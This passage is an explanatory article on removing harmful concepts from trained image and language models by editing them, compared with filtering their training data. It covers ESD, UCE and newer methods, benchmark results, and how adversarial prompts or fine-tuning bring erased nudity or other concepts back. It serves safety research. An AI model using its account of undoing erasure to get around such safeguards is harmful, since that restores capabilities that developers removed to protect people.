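# Editing a trained model instead of curating its training data

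## What do a post-hoc edit and data curation each change?

Post-hoc editing and data curation are two ways to keep an AI model from doing something harmful, such as producing sexually explicit pictures, imitating a living painter's style, or giving laboratory advice useful to someone building a biological weapon. Data curation means choosing what the model trains on. Its main form is filtering, which removes unwanted items from the data before training begins. A post-hoc edit changes a model that has already finished training, to remove or suppress something it can do at a small fraction of what the training cost.

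Developers often discover such a problem only after they have paid to train the model. They can then filter the data and retrain, edit the finished model, or leave the model unchanged and block bad requests and outputs with a separate filter. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared these options for image generators in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* and argued for editing. Retraining is slow and expensive. The filtered retraining behind the image model Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours. A separate filter is easy to install, but anyone with a copy of the model can switch it off. The paper argued that an edit is about as quick as a filter and also permanent. Most of the later dispute is about whether edits are permanent.

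### What training puts into a model

Image generators and language models are both neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, so the weights store whatever the model learns.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first collect and clean the data. Pretraining then exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on a small dataset, for instance to turn a general text predictor into a chatbot. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars,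 more than someone who only wants to fix one fault could usually afford. Many post-hoc edits are short rounds of fine-tuning, while others calculate the new weights directly from a formula.

A language model works on tokens, which are roughly word-sized pieces of text. Given a string of tokens x₁…xₖ, the network assigns a probability p(xₖ₊₁ | x₁…xₖ) to every token that could come next. To write, the program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log p over the training text, which means putting high probability on the tokens that actually came next. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that the ideal solution matches how often each token follows each string in the training data.

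Filtering changes the training text, and therefore what training optimises the weights to fit. A post-hoc edit changes the weights after training, when the network's internal structure has already formed around the unwanted material.

A text-to-image diffusion model learns instead to predict noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture and has the network predict that noise. The error is the squared difference between the real noise and the prediction. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise the network predicts, perhaps 50 times. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in much of this research, does all this on a compressed version of the picture. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes its three parts: an autoencoder that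 compresses pictures and expands them again, the denoising network, and a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers for the denoising network.

The prompt steers by comparison. At every step the denoiser makes two noise predictions for the same half-finished picture z, one with the prompt c and one without. Writing these as ε(z, c) and ε(z), the program uses

ε(z) + α[ε(z, c) − ε(z)], with α greater than 1,

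which exaggerates whatever difference the prompt made. If the prompt asks for a Van Gogh, each step pushes the picture further toward Van Gogh than it would otherwise have gone. An edit can therefore act on the link between the words and the push, or it can damage the network's ability to draw the thing at all. From the outside both may look like success.

Concept erasure stops an image model from depicting a named thing, person or style, and unlearning suppresses a body of knowledge in a language model. Either way, the developer has to specify what to remove and what to keep. The forget set is the material whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the material on which performance should stay the same. In unlearning, the forget set is usually a collection of documents. The one for hazardous biology that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used in *Deep Ignorance*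 holds 24,453 of them. For image models, a name or short description can be enough. The method of Gandikota and colleagues takes only a short description of the concept, because a model may have learned something like nudity from more pictures than anyone could list.

A fix can target a model's capability, which is what it is able to do, or its propensity, which is what it tends to do when asked or left alone. A chatbot whose weights contain the steps for making a nerve agent, but which declines to give them, has the capability without the propensity. Teaching a chatbot to refuse targets its propensity, while filtering the chemistry out of its training data targets its capability, as edits usually do. The quickest way to check an edit is to look at the model's outputs, but these depend on both capability and propensity.

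### Why open release changes the problem

A closed-weight model runs on computers the developer controls, and users reach it only through a service. Anybody can download and modify an open-weight model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, so further training can matter for closed models too.

A developer cannot recall an openly released model, because every downloaded copy is complete and works without the developer. Hosting sites can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot force anyone to adopt a repair. It can only release a new version and hope people switch, whereas the operator of a closed model can fix it for every user by changing its own copy.

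Outside monitoring fails for a similar reason. Filters on requests and outputs are separate programs from the model, so anyone running it on their own hardware can leave them out. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but users could easily disable it because the code and weights were public.

Blocking is therefore not an option for an open-weight model, and any protection the developer wants to last has to be in the weights. The stakes have risen as open models have improved. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK government's AI institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Closed weights can also leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025 but warned that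 security at some companies may not stop sophisticated attackers.

### Four tests for a fix

The simplest test of an edit or a filter checks whether the capability is gone under ordinary use. Researchers ask an image model for the erased concept and count the pictures in which a classifier finds it, or they give a language model an exam on the unwanted subject. Exam scores can be raised by shortcuts that require no knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a standard four-option exam in hazardous biology, compared with 25% for guessing.

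Further training can restore a capability that the developer removed. Fine-tuning is benign if it serves ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to company documents, and adversarial if it aims to restore what was removed. Tamper resistance is the amount of adversarial fine-tuning needed to restore the capability, measured in training steps, tokens or money. O'Brien and colleagues reported that existing safeguards for open models fail within several hundred steps or fewer, while their models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps.

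A third test is whether the fix damages anything else. An edit that removes one painter's style can degrade the model's imitations of other painters, and a filter that discards papers on dangerous viruses may also discard some useful medical research. An edit can use a retain set, which is a set of examples of what the model should keep, but this protects only what someone thought to include.

Finally, there is the matter of cost. Filtering before pretraining costs only what it takes to sort the data, but filtering afterward also means paying for the whole training run again, so an edit starts to look very attractive.

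How much each test matters depends on how the model is released. A company that publishes its weights can't accept a poor result on the second test, but one that offers no fine-tuning can, as long as its weights stay private.

### Hiding a capability and removing it

A model can pass the first test and fail the second. The best-known explanation comes from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which O'Brien and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. According to this explanation, fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, "creating the illusion that they have been modified".

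The evidence comes mostly from small networks on artificial tasks, where the researchers knew exactly which abilities the networks had learned in pretraining. One network learned to count how often certain letters, chiefly *a*, appeared in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings built so that *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*. A network can solve this by continuing to count *a* and adding one, and that seems to be roughly what happened. Deleting only 5 to 15 neurons improved the old skill again and worsened the new one. A linear probe, a very simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, could also recover the count of *a* from networks that no longer gave it as output. Jain and colleagues therefore define a capability by what such a probe can find at some layer, and not by the final answer alone.

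Their other main experiment is closer to the problem a developer faces. They pretrained small language models to write simple stories, fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists, and then trained them on twists again. The control, a small example of data curation, was a model pretrained on data without twists. The table shows results for one of the models in which fine-tuning had best suppressed twists.

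| Further training on twists | Stories with a twist, suppressed model | Stories with a twist, control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% |
| 30 steps | 56% | 31% |
| 300 steps | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 steps | 75% | 81% |

Before the extra training the two models looked the same. Thirty steps were enough to separate them, which is hard to explain if the fine-tuning had really deleted anything. But the control learned twists too, and by 3,000 steps it had caught up on this measure, so leaving the material out bought time and not immunity. (The percentages are noisy. Another of the suppressed models went from 88% at 30 steps to 50% at 300. On the smoother measure of prediction error, the controls never caught up.)

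This result may not hold for all edits. The models were tiny, and they were edited with ordinary fine-tuning rather than a procedure designed to destroy knowledge. Larger learning rates, which adjust the weights more at each step, did change more of what lay underneath.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since tested the same idea over the course of fine-tuning. They pretrained networks on an artificial grammar in which, in the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned the networks on text that used only three, so the other three were "deleted". The share of deleted expansions in the output fell quickly from about half to almost nothing. The networks still represented deleted and surviving expansions as equivalent, and could still use the deleted ones as context to predict what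 came next. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two processes seem to have different causes. Suppression comes from a steady push on the weights, which moves a weight in proportion to ηt after t steps at learning rate η. The slow decay looks like accumulated random jitter, which moves a weight only in proportion to η√t. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make suppression happen three times as fast and the decay nine times as fast, and the measured curves fit this scaling. The hidden knowledge wears away because the fine-tuning data no longer maintain it, though nothing in the fine-tuning directly targets it. Anything else missing from those data would presumably wear away too.

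The pattern also appeared in natural language. Luo and colleagues trained a model on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its internal handling of French broke down only after that point. The model recovered French immediately if they reintroduced it before the breakdown, but relearned it far less readily if they waited until afterwards. In two larger open models for writing code, the separation appeared only in limited cases, so it is still unclear how far it extends to models of practical size.

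Image models show a similar split. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish edits that steer the model around a concept from edits that make the concept itself unlikely. They tested seven editing methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. After one method, which rewrites the layers where the prompt enters, a classifier found the erased concept in 4.4% of pictures made from ordinary prompts, but in 71.2% when the researchers searched for inputs that would bring it back. With a harsher method, which trains the model directly against the concept, the figure was 0.6% in both cases. However, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of that model's pictures, against 75.0% for the gentler edit. At least among these methods, more thorough removal tended to do more damage to unrelated concepts.

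Definitions of hiding and removing a capability vary. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as concealed if some prompt or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. By that rule, two common unlearning methods count as erasure, even though light fine-tuning can restore some of what they remove. The rule is reasonable for a closed service where outsiders can't train the model, but it is too generous for a model that people can download, because those most interested in the missing capability can do the fine-tuning themselves.

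## How does an edit erase a concept from an image model, and did it beat filtered training?

In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that it stopped producing most nudity, using only the word "nudity" and the model's own noise predictions. On their main test, the edited model produced about a third as many images with exposed body parts as version 2.0, which Stability AI had trained on filtered pictures. However, version 2.0 differed from 1.4 in more than its training data, so the test doesn't cleanly compare editing with filtering. The edit also made the model worse at drawing unrelated objects.

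### Steering away from a concept

The method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from a formula for what the edited model should generate. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model generates picture x, and P(c | x) the probability that x shows the concept c. The edited model should generate x with a probability proportional to

P(x) / P(c | x)^η.

The edit makes the model less likely to generate pictures that show the concept and more likely to generate pictures that probably don't. The number η (eta) sets how strong this shift is.

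A diffusion model never computes these probabilities. At each step it needs only the gradient of log P(x), the direction in which a small change makes the picture more probable. Its noise prediction is that direction with the sign flipped and some rescaling. The logarithm of the formula above is log P(x) − η log P(c | x), plus a constant. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) = P(x | c)P(c) / P(x). Since P(c) does not depend on the picture, the gradient of log P(c | x) is the gradient of log P(x | c) minus the gradient of log P(x). The original model already predicts noise with the prompt and without it, which supplies both terms. Putting noise predictions in place of gradients gives the target for the edited model:

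ε(z) − η[ε(z, c) − ε(z)].

ESD thus subtracts the difference that ordinary generation exaggerates.

Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one trainable. The trainable copy starts generating a picture from the prompt c and stops partway. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without. The program combines the two predictions into the target and adjusts the trainable copy's weights so that its own prediction for c moves closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, with one picture per step.

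Suppose that at one point in the picture the frozen copy predicts noise of 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Generation then multiplies the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions by a strength α, typically 7.5. The original model would use 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. If the edit leaves the no-prompt prediction unchanged, the edited model would use 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05. The prompt "Van Gogh" therefore pushes the picture away from his style about as strongly as it pushed toward it before the edit.

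To match the target exactly, the edited network would still have to represent what the concept looks like to steer the image away from it. That fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning tends to hide abilities, and it may be one reason erased concepts can return.

### Editing the word or the picture

Stable Diffusion's denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, where each region of the picture receives information from the words most relevant to it. The other layers process only the picture, including the self-attention layers, which relate its parts to each other. Gandikota and colleagues mapped what cross-attention and self-attention each contributed while the model drew a car. Cross-attention's contribution depended on the word "car" being in the prompt, but self-attention added car features with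 or without it.

An artist's style usually appears because a user typed the artist's name. A version of the edit called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which weakens the link between the name and the style and mostly preserves other painters' styles. Another version, ESD-u, changes the other layers instead. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removes some of his features from the model's imitations of other artists.

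A small user study supports the choice of ESD-x for styles. Thirteen people saw five real works by an artist, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. Other real works by the artist averaged 3.85, and the unedited model's imitations averaged 3.21. After ESD-x erased the artist, the imitations averaged 1.12. When it erased a different artist instead, they averaged 2.92, so erasing one artist interfered slightly with the others. The edit also affected prompts worded differently from the erased phrase. After the researchers erased paraphrases such as "Parisian Iron Lady", prompts that named the Eiffel Tower produced it in 38 of 100 pictures on average, down from 79.

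Nudity is a different problem because the model often produces it even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Cutting the link to one word does little to prevent this. On prompts from a "sexual" category, automatic classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's pictures. With η = 3, the share fell to 23% for ESD-x and 12% for ESD-u. The researchers therefore used ESD-u for nudity and for whole classes of objects.

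### The comparison with filtered training

For the main test, Gandikota and colleagues generated pictures from the 4,703 prompts in Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a public test of whether image models produce offensive content. They counted exposed body parts with NudeNet, an automatic detector. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts. Version 2.0 produced 417, or 48% fewer, and version 1.4 after ESD produced 134, or 83% fewer.

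The 796 and the 134 come from the same model before and after an edit, so the edit explains the difference. The 417 comes from a different model. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers trained it from scratch on pictures that passed a strict classifier for explicit material and that an automatic rater scored at least 4.5 for aesthetic quality. The model also had a new text encoder. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) adds that the filter for explicit material sharply reduced the number of people in the training pictures, and that the company loosened it for version 2.1 after users complained.

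It's hard to say which way these differences bias the result. Fewer people in the training data should mean fewer exposed bodies in the output, which would make version 2.0 look better. A text encoder that follows suggestive prompts more closely could have the opposite effect. A clean test would have repeated version 1.4's training on filtered pictures with everything else unchanged. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledged that the cost of training makes it difficult to tie specific changes in the data to what a model can do. The model card also says the filter only partly mitigated the adult content in the source data. The figure of 417 therefore reflects filtering with one classifier at one threshold, and a better filter might have lowered it.

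The detector is another weak point. Gandikota and colleagues found that NudeNet gave too many false alarms for male genitalia. Their check by hand showed that ESD had removed male genitalia completely and version 2.0 had removed 60%. The totals also mix different body parts. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got 665 detections, of which 302 were armpits, bellies and feet. ESD reduced the total to 123, an 82% cut close to the original result, and reduced exposed female breasts from 313 to 27. However, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers as ESD, reported a cut of only 64% for ESD on the same prompts.

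The I2P prompts are a mild test. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, point out that only 2.8% of I2P images had a NudeNet probability above 50%. They had a language model write about 10,000 varied prompts for each unwanted concept. On the new prompts for a category that includes violence as well as nudity, the unedited model produced the unwanted content in 64.7% of pictures, and the model edited with ESD still produced it in 34.3%. That is a reduction of about half, much smaller than 83%, although the broader category explains some of the gap.

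The I2P prompts were also not adversarial. Sun and colleagues tested the ESD model with six sets of prompts optimised to bring nudity back, and these had success rates of 27% to 67%. They did not test version 2.0, so their results don't show whether filtering would have resisted better.

It still seems safe to conclude that, on ordinary prompts, a short edit suppressed nudity better than a large retraining run on filtered data. Detector errors alone are unlikely to explain the margin. But the comparison covers only one edit and one filtered model, and showing that editing beats filtering in general would take a better-matched pair.

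### What else the edit damages

Raising η erases more nudity but also does more damage to the model's other images. Gandikota and colleagues edited three models at different strengths, had each model draw ten kinds of object, with 1,000 pictures per kind, and checked whether a standard classifier still recognised the objects.

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
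| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 1 to 10 removed another 9 percentage points of nudity but increased the damage almost fivefold. The objects included golf balls and churches, which have no obvious connection to nudity.

The problem would not have shown up in a common quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which can improve even when a model draws particular things worse. FID compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower is better. At η = 1 it improved slightly, from 14.50 to 13.68. Gandikota and colleagues suggest this is because the reference photographs contain no nudity.

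Erasing an object class did more harm. The researchers made ten edited models, each with one of the ten classes erased. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%. But accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing French horns worked almost perfectly (99.6% to 0.4%) but did the most damage, lowering accuracy on the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing churches did the least damage but worked worst, since the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of pictures. The edit tended to remove the crosses from a church but leave the building itself.

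Moon and colleagues looked for side effects more systematically. For each erased concept, they picked the 100 dictionary words closest to it according to CLIP, a model that places words and pictures in a shared space, and asked the edited model for pictures of each. After ESD erased Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, the share of successful banana pictures fell from 0.8 to 0.2, and the share for lemons fell from 0.9 to 0.3. A developer erasing Pikachu might think to protect other cartoon characters, but probably not bananas. Each of these figures comes from only ten pictures, but the average share across all the concepts they tested also fell, from 0.59 to 0.26.

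### Calculating the new weights directly

ESD adjusts a model's weights through many small corrections. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, instead calculates the new weights from a formula in less than a minute. It changes only the cross-attention layers.

Each word of the prompt reaches a cross-attention layer as a vector c, a list of numbers, which the layer multiplies by two matrices. One product, the key, determines which regions of the picture the word affects, and the other, the value, determines what the word adds there. UCE replaces both matrices. For each old matrix W₀, it finds the new matrix W that minimises

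Σ_E ‖Wc − v*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wc − W₀c‖².

The first sum runs over the set E of concepts to erase. The vector v* is what the old matrix produced for some harmless substitute, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. The second sum runs over the set P of concepts to preserve, whose outputs should stay as they were. This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_E v*cᵀ + Σ_P W₀ccᵀ)(Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹.

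The inverse exists only if the listed concepts together cover every direction in the space of word vectors. *Empty SPACE* (2026) gives a version of the objective with a third term that guarantees the inverse exists.

An example with two-number vectors shows where side effects come from. Let W₀ be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The concept to erase is (1, 0), and its new output should be (0, 0). The concept to preserve is (0.6, 0.8).

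Erasing (1, 0) forces the first column of W to be zero. The preserved concept must then get its whole output from the second column, so 0.8 times that column has to equal (0.6, 0.8). The second column is therefore (0.75, 1), and

W = [0 0.75; 0 1],

with a semicolon between the rows. Both requirements hold exactly, and the objective is zero. Now take a third concept, (0, 1), which is on neither list. It had nothing in common with the erased concept, and its output used to be (0, 1). After the edit its output is (0.75, 1).

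The preserved concept overlapped with the erased one. Once the edit removed the shared part, the matrix could reproduce the preserved concept only from the remaining input, which changed every other concept that uses that input. Without the preservation requirement, the matrix could have left (0, 1) unchanged, but (0.6, 0.8) would have become (0, 0.8). Protecting a close neighbour therefore moved the damage to concepts that nobody was checking.

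Adding (0, 1) to the preservation list does not solve the problem, because no matrix can meet all three requirements exactly in two dimensions. The least-squares solution becomes [0.18 0.24; 0 1]. The vector (0, 1) now changes much less, to (0.24, 1), but 18% of the erased concept survives, and the first preserved concept becomes (0.3, 0.8).

Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves far more room. When UCE erased one object class at a time without a list of concepts to protect, recognition of the erased class fell to 2.6% on average, while recognition of the other classes was 79.8%, slightly above the original 78.2%. On the same ten classes, UCE erased more of the target class than ESD and did less damage to the others.

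Erasing too many artists damages the model. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and listed the rest for preservation. With 100 erased, the FID was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49. With 500 erased, it rose to 72.40, which means the pictures were badly degraded. The researchers suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general drawing ability. Conflicts between requirements, as in the small example, could also be part of the explanation.

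Because UCE edits only the route from words to pictures, it should work best when the concept is tied to a name. Moon and colleagues' results fit this. For celebrities, UCE cut the share of pictures showing the person from 62.8% to 0.1%. For the category with nudity and violence, it cut the share showing the concept only from 64.7% to 60.3%, while ESD cut it to 34.3%. UCE did much less harm to neighbouring words, for which the average share of successful pictures fell from 0.59 to 0.54 after editing. None of the seven methods in the benchmark came first on every measure.

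### Newer image models

Many current image models no longer use a U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3 and the widely used open-weight model Flux use transformers, the architecture behind language models. They also train by flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction to move a noisy picture to make it clean. *EraseAnything++* (2026) describes this shift and extends erasure to video.

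The switch from noise to velocity turns out to be manageable. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) left ESD out of its Flux tests as incompatible, but Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, put velocities into the same formula:

v(z) − η[v(z, c) − v(z)].

The loss of separate cross-attention layers is a bigger obstacle. Flux still processes text and picture in two streams before merging them, so an edit can target the text side. On Flux, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) follows UCE's approach by editing certain embedding layers instead of cross-attention layers. Z-Image, a newer model with 6 billion weights, joins text and picture into a single sequence and uses the same matrices for both, so changing them to suppress a word also changes how the model generates the picture. When Jiang and colleagues applied existing fine-tuning edits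 directly to Z-Image, it produced noise.

To fix this, Z-Erase adds small trainable matrices that act only on the text part of the sequence, and it freezes the path for the picture. It also changes how training balances erasing against preserving. ESD sets its strength in advance, while Z-Erase measures at each step how much the predictions for unrelated prompts have drifted. If the drift exceeds a fixed tolerance, it gives more weight to preservation, and otherwise the erasure continues.

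*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLOCK, a method that removes concepts without fine-tuning the large network. Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and similar models have a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network. BLOCK replaces this layer with a much wider one trained to give the same outputs, in which only 32 features are active for any one token of the prompt. The researchers find the features that respond to the unwanted concept and change their outputs to match those for an empty prompt. With BLOCK, removing ten styles one after another caused only a gradual decline, whereas UCE got sharply worse as its changes accumulated.

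The table gives nudity counts on I2P prompts, with FID in brackets. FID values are comparable only within a row. The newer edit in the first row is TRCE, a fine-tuning method from 2025.

| Base model | Unedited | ESD | UCE | Newer edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 665 (17.00) | 123 (18.23) | 182 (17.52) | TRCE: 18 (17.16) |
| Flux (Kumar and colleagues) | 605 (21.32) | not tested | 173 (30.71) | BLOCK: 153 (22.78) |
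| Z-Image Turbo (Jiang and colleagues) | 649 (26.33) | 362 (31.96) | 157 (38.38) | Z-Erase: 161 (26.46) |

UCE still removes most nudity from the transformer models, but it badly harms picture quality, which it did not do on Stable Diffusion. ESD removes less than half on Z-Image, even with the repair that stops the model collapsing. The newer edits mostly restore the earlier balance between removal and picture quality, but they don't remove much more nudity than UCE does. TRCE gets down to 18 on Stable Diffusion, so erasure is still somewhat less effective on transformers.

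These numbers need some caution because they come from papers that each propose a competing method. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the rival method AdaVD left 582 detections and had an FID of 163, which looks like the result of a faulty set-up. The gains also vary by concept. On ten entities such as churches, Z-Erase lowered a CLIP-based recognition score for the erased entity only from 24.7 to 23.1. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed objects more often than BLOCK did (84% against 68%), though it did more harm to other objects.

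Other recent work tries to locate the concept more precisely. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) swapped two parts of the prompt's internal representation, the keys and the values, between "cat" and "dog". Swapping the values turned one animal into the other, while swapping the keys changed little, which suggests an edit could leave the keys unchanged. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) trains a separate erasure for each concept and combines them into one small add-on for Flux. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edits only the CLIP text encoder, and the edited encoder works in Flux without further training.

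An edit confined to the text encoder is easy to undo if a user can put the original encoder back. Kumar and colleagues present BLOCK as persistent because it replaces a layer that the model cannot run without. But if the model is already public, anyone can copy the original layer from the earlier release. The protection makes more sense for a developer who publishes only the edited weights.

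## Does an edit or a filter hold up better in an image model?

When Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD in 2023, they wrote in their abstract that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In the introduction they claimed only that users could not circumvent it easily. Even the weaker claim has not held up well, because ordinary fine-tuning can reverse ESD and most similar edits when nobody is trying to. A filter should hold up better under ordinary fine-tuning, because a model can't recover what it never learned. But filters for image data let some unwanted pictures through, and even a perfect filter does little to stop someone who deliberately teaches the model the missing concept.

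### Erased concepts that come back

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, used seven editing methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the edited models for 1,000 steps on pictures that did not show the erased concept. In many cases the concept returned, an effect they call concept resurgence.

They tried four erasure tasks: 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and four unsafe themes (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment). After each step, automatic classifiers measured the share of the model's images that still contained the unwanted content. The table gives that share before and after fine-tuning for three of the tasks.

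| Edit | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.355 | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
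| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

The first five methods work by fine-tuning, while MACE combines some fine-tuning with a formula like UCE's. The extra training undid nearly all of ESD's edit, raising the share of pictures in which the classifier recognised the erased celebrities from 14.4% to 95.0%. EraseDiff seemed to erase celebrities perfectly, but it also failed after the extra training. Results were similar for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the celebrity score rose from 0.291 to 0.929 for ESD but only from 0.002 to 0.004 for UCE.

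The "unrelated" fine-tuning pictures always came from the same broad domain as the erased concept, so it is unclear how often fine-tuning on, say, landscapes would bring back an erased face. For the celebrity task, the pictures showed other celebrities in the same kinds of portrait. For the object task, though, they showed things like trout, bees and roses, and that was enough to bring back cars and ships.

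Iron Man reappeared less often. The worst case was EraseDiff, which rose from 0 to 0.367, while ESD reached 0.100. That task used only five prompts, so the numbers are rough.

Resurgence can also start after only 20 steps of fine-tuning, as it did in a model from which MACE had erased ten celebrities. With ESD, resurgence got much worse as the number of erased concepts grew, but the other six methods showed no such trend. Fine-tuned models occasionally produced an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car instead of an airplane. This happened in fewer than 1% of prompts, and never with three of the seven methods, but it would affect people who had no interest in the erased concept.

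UCE is the exception in the table, and it holds up well for celebrities. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested it harder than most of the other methods, retraining all of the model's weights after a lighter form of fine-tuning had no effect. They suspect that UCE lasts because it directly ties a name to something more general, such as "a person", so fine-tuning on other people is unlikely to reconnect the name to the face.

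On unsafe content, however, UCE was stable partly because it had removed little that fine-tuning could restore. The researchers chose prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures at least 70% of the time, and 64.9% of pictures were still unsafe after the UCE edit. MACE did better, cutting the share to 27.5%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 31.9%.

An edit also survives accidents more easily than deliberate attacks. After UCE, the model can presumably still draw the erased concept, and Lu and colleagues often recovered concepts after this kind of edit without any fine-tuning.

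### Why training on other pictures can undo an edit

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a very simple diffusion model in which a single matrix W replaces the whole network. Training mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε to get

xₜ = √αₜ x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) ε,

and adjusts W so that Wxₜ comes closer to ε. The number αₜ is close to 1 when the picture contains little noise and close to 0 when it is almost all noise.

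In this model, the erased concept is a set of directions C in the space of pictures. A perfect edit makes the output of W zero in all of those directions. Fine-tuning then pushes W in various directions of its own, which together span a set S. For each direction in S, one can measure its overlap with C as the squared cosine of the angle between them. Let γ be the smallest of these overlaps. The paper's first result is that the push into the forgotten directions is at least

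2√(1 − αₜ) · √γ.

If every direction in S points even slightly toward C, this quantity is greater than zero, and some return is inevitable however thorough the edit was.

Suppose all the pushes go in one direction, 84 degrees from the forgotten concept's direction and so nearly perpendicular to it. The cosine of that angle is 0.1, so √γ is also 0.1. At αₜ = 0.75, the push toward the forgotten concept is at least 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1.

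How far the weights move in response depends on the fine-tuning pictures. Apart from a constant, the paper's second result divides the push by

αₜλ + (1 − αₜ),

where λ measures how much those pictures vary in the forgotten directions. With λ = 1 and the same αₜ, the divisor is 1. With λ = 0 it falls to 0.25, and the same push moves the weights four times as far. When the pictures barely vary in some direction, a change to the weights there hardly affects the training error, so training does little to hold those weights in place. This may be why pictures that have almost nothing to do with a concept can still help to revive it.

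The bound guarantees nothing if even one direction in S is exactly perpendicular to C, because γ is the smallest overlap and is then zero. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that any overlap is enough, which goes further than their bound. They also leave open whether the result carries over to real, nonlinear networks. Their model has no words or separate layers, so it can't explain why ESD collapsed while UCE held. It does make resurgence seem much less mysterious, since directions in a large network are rarely exactly perpendicular.

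### What an edited model still contains

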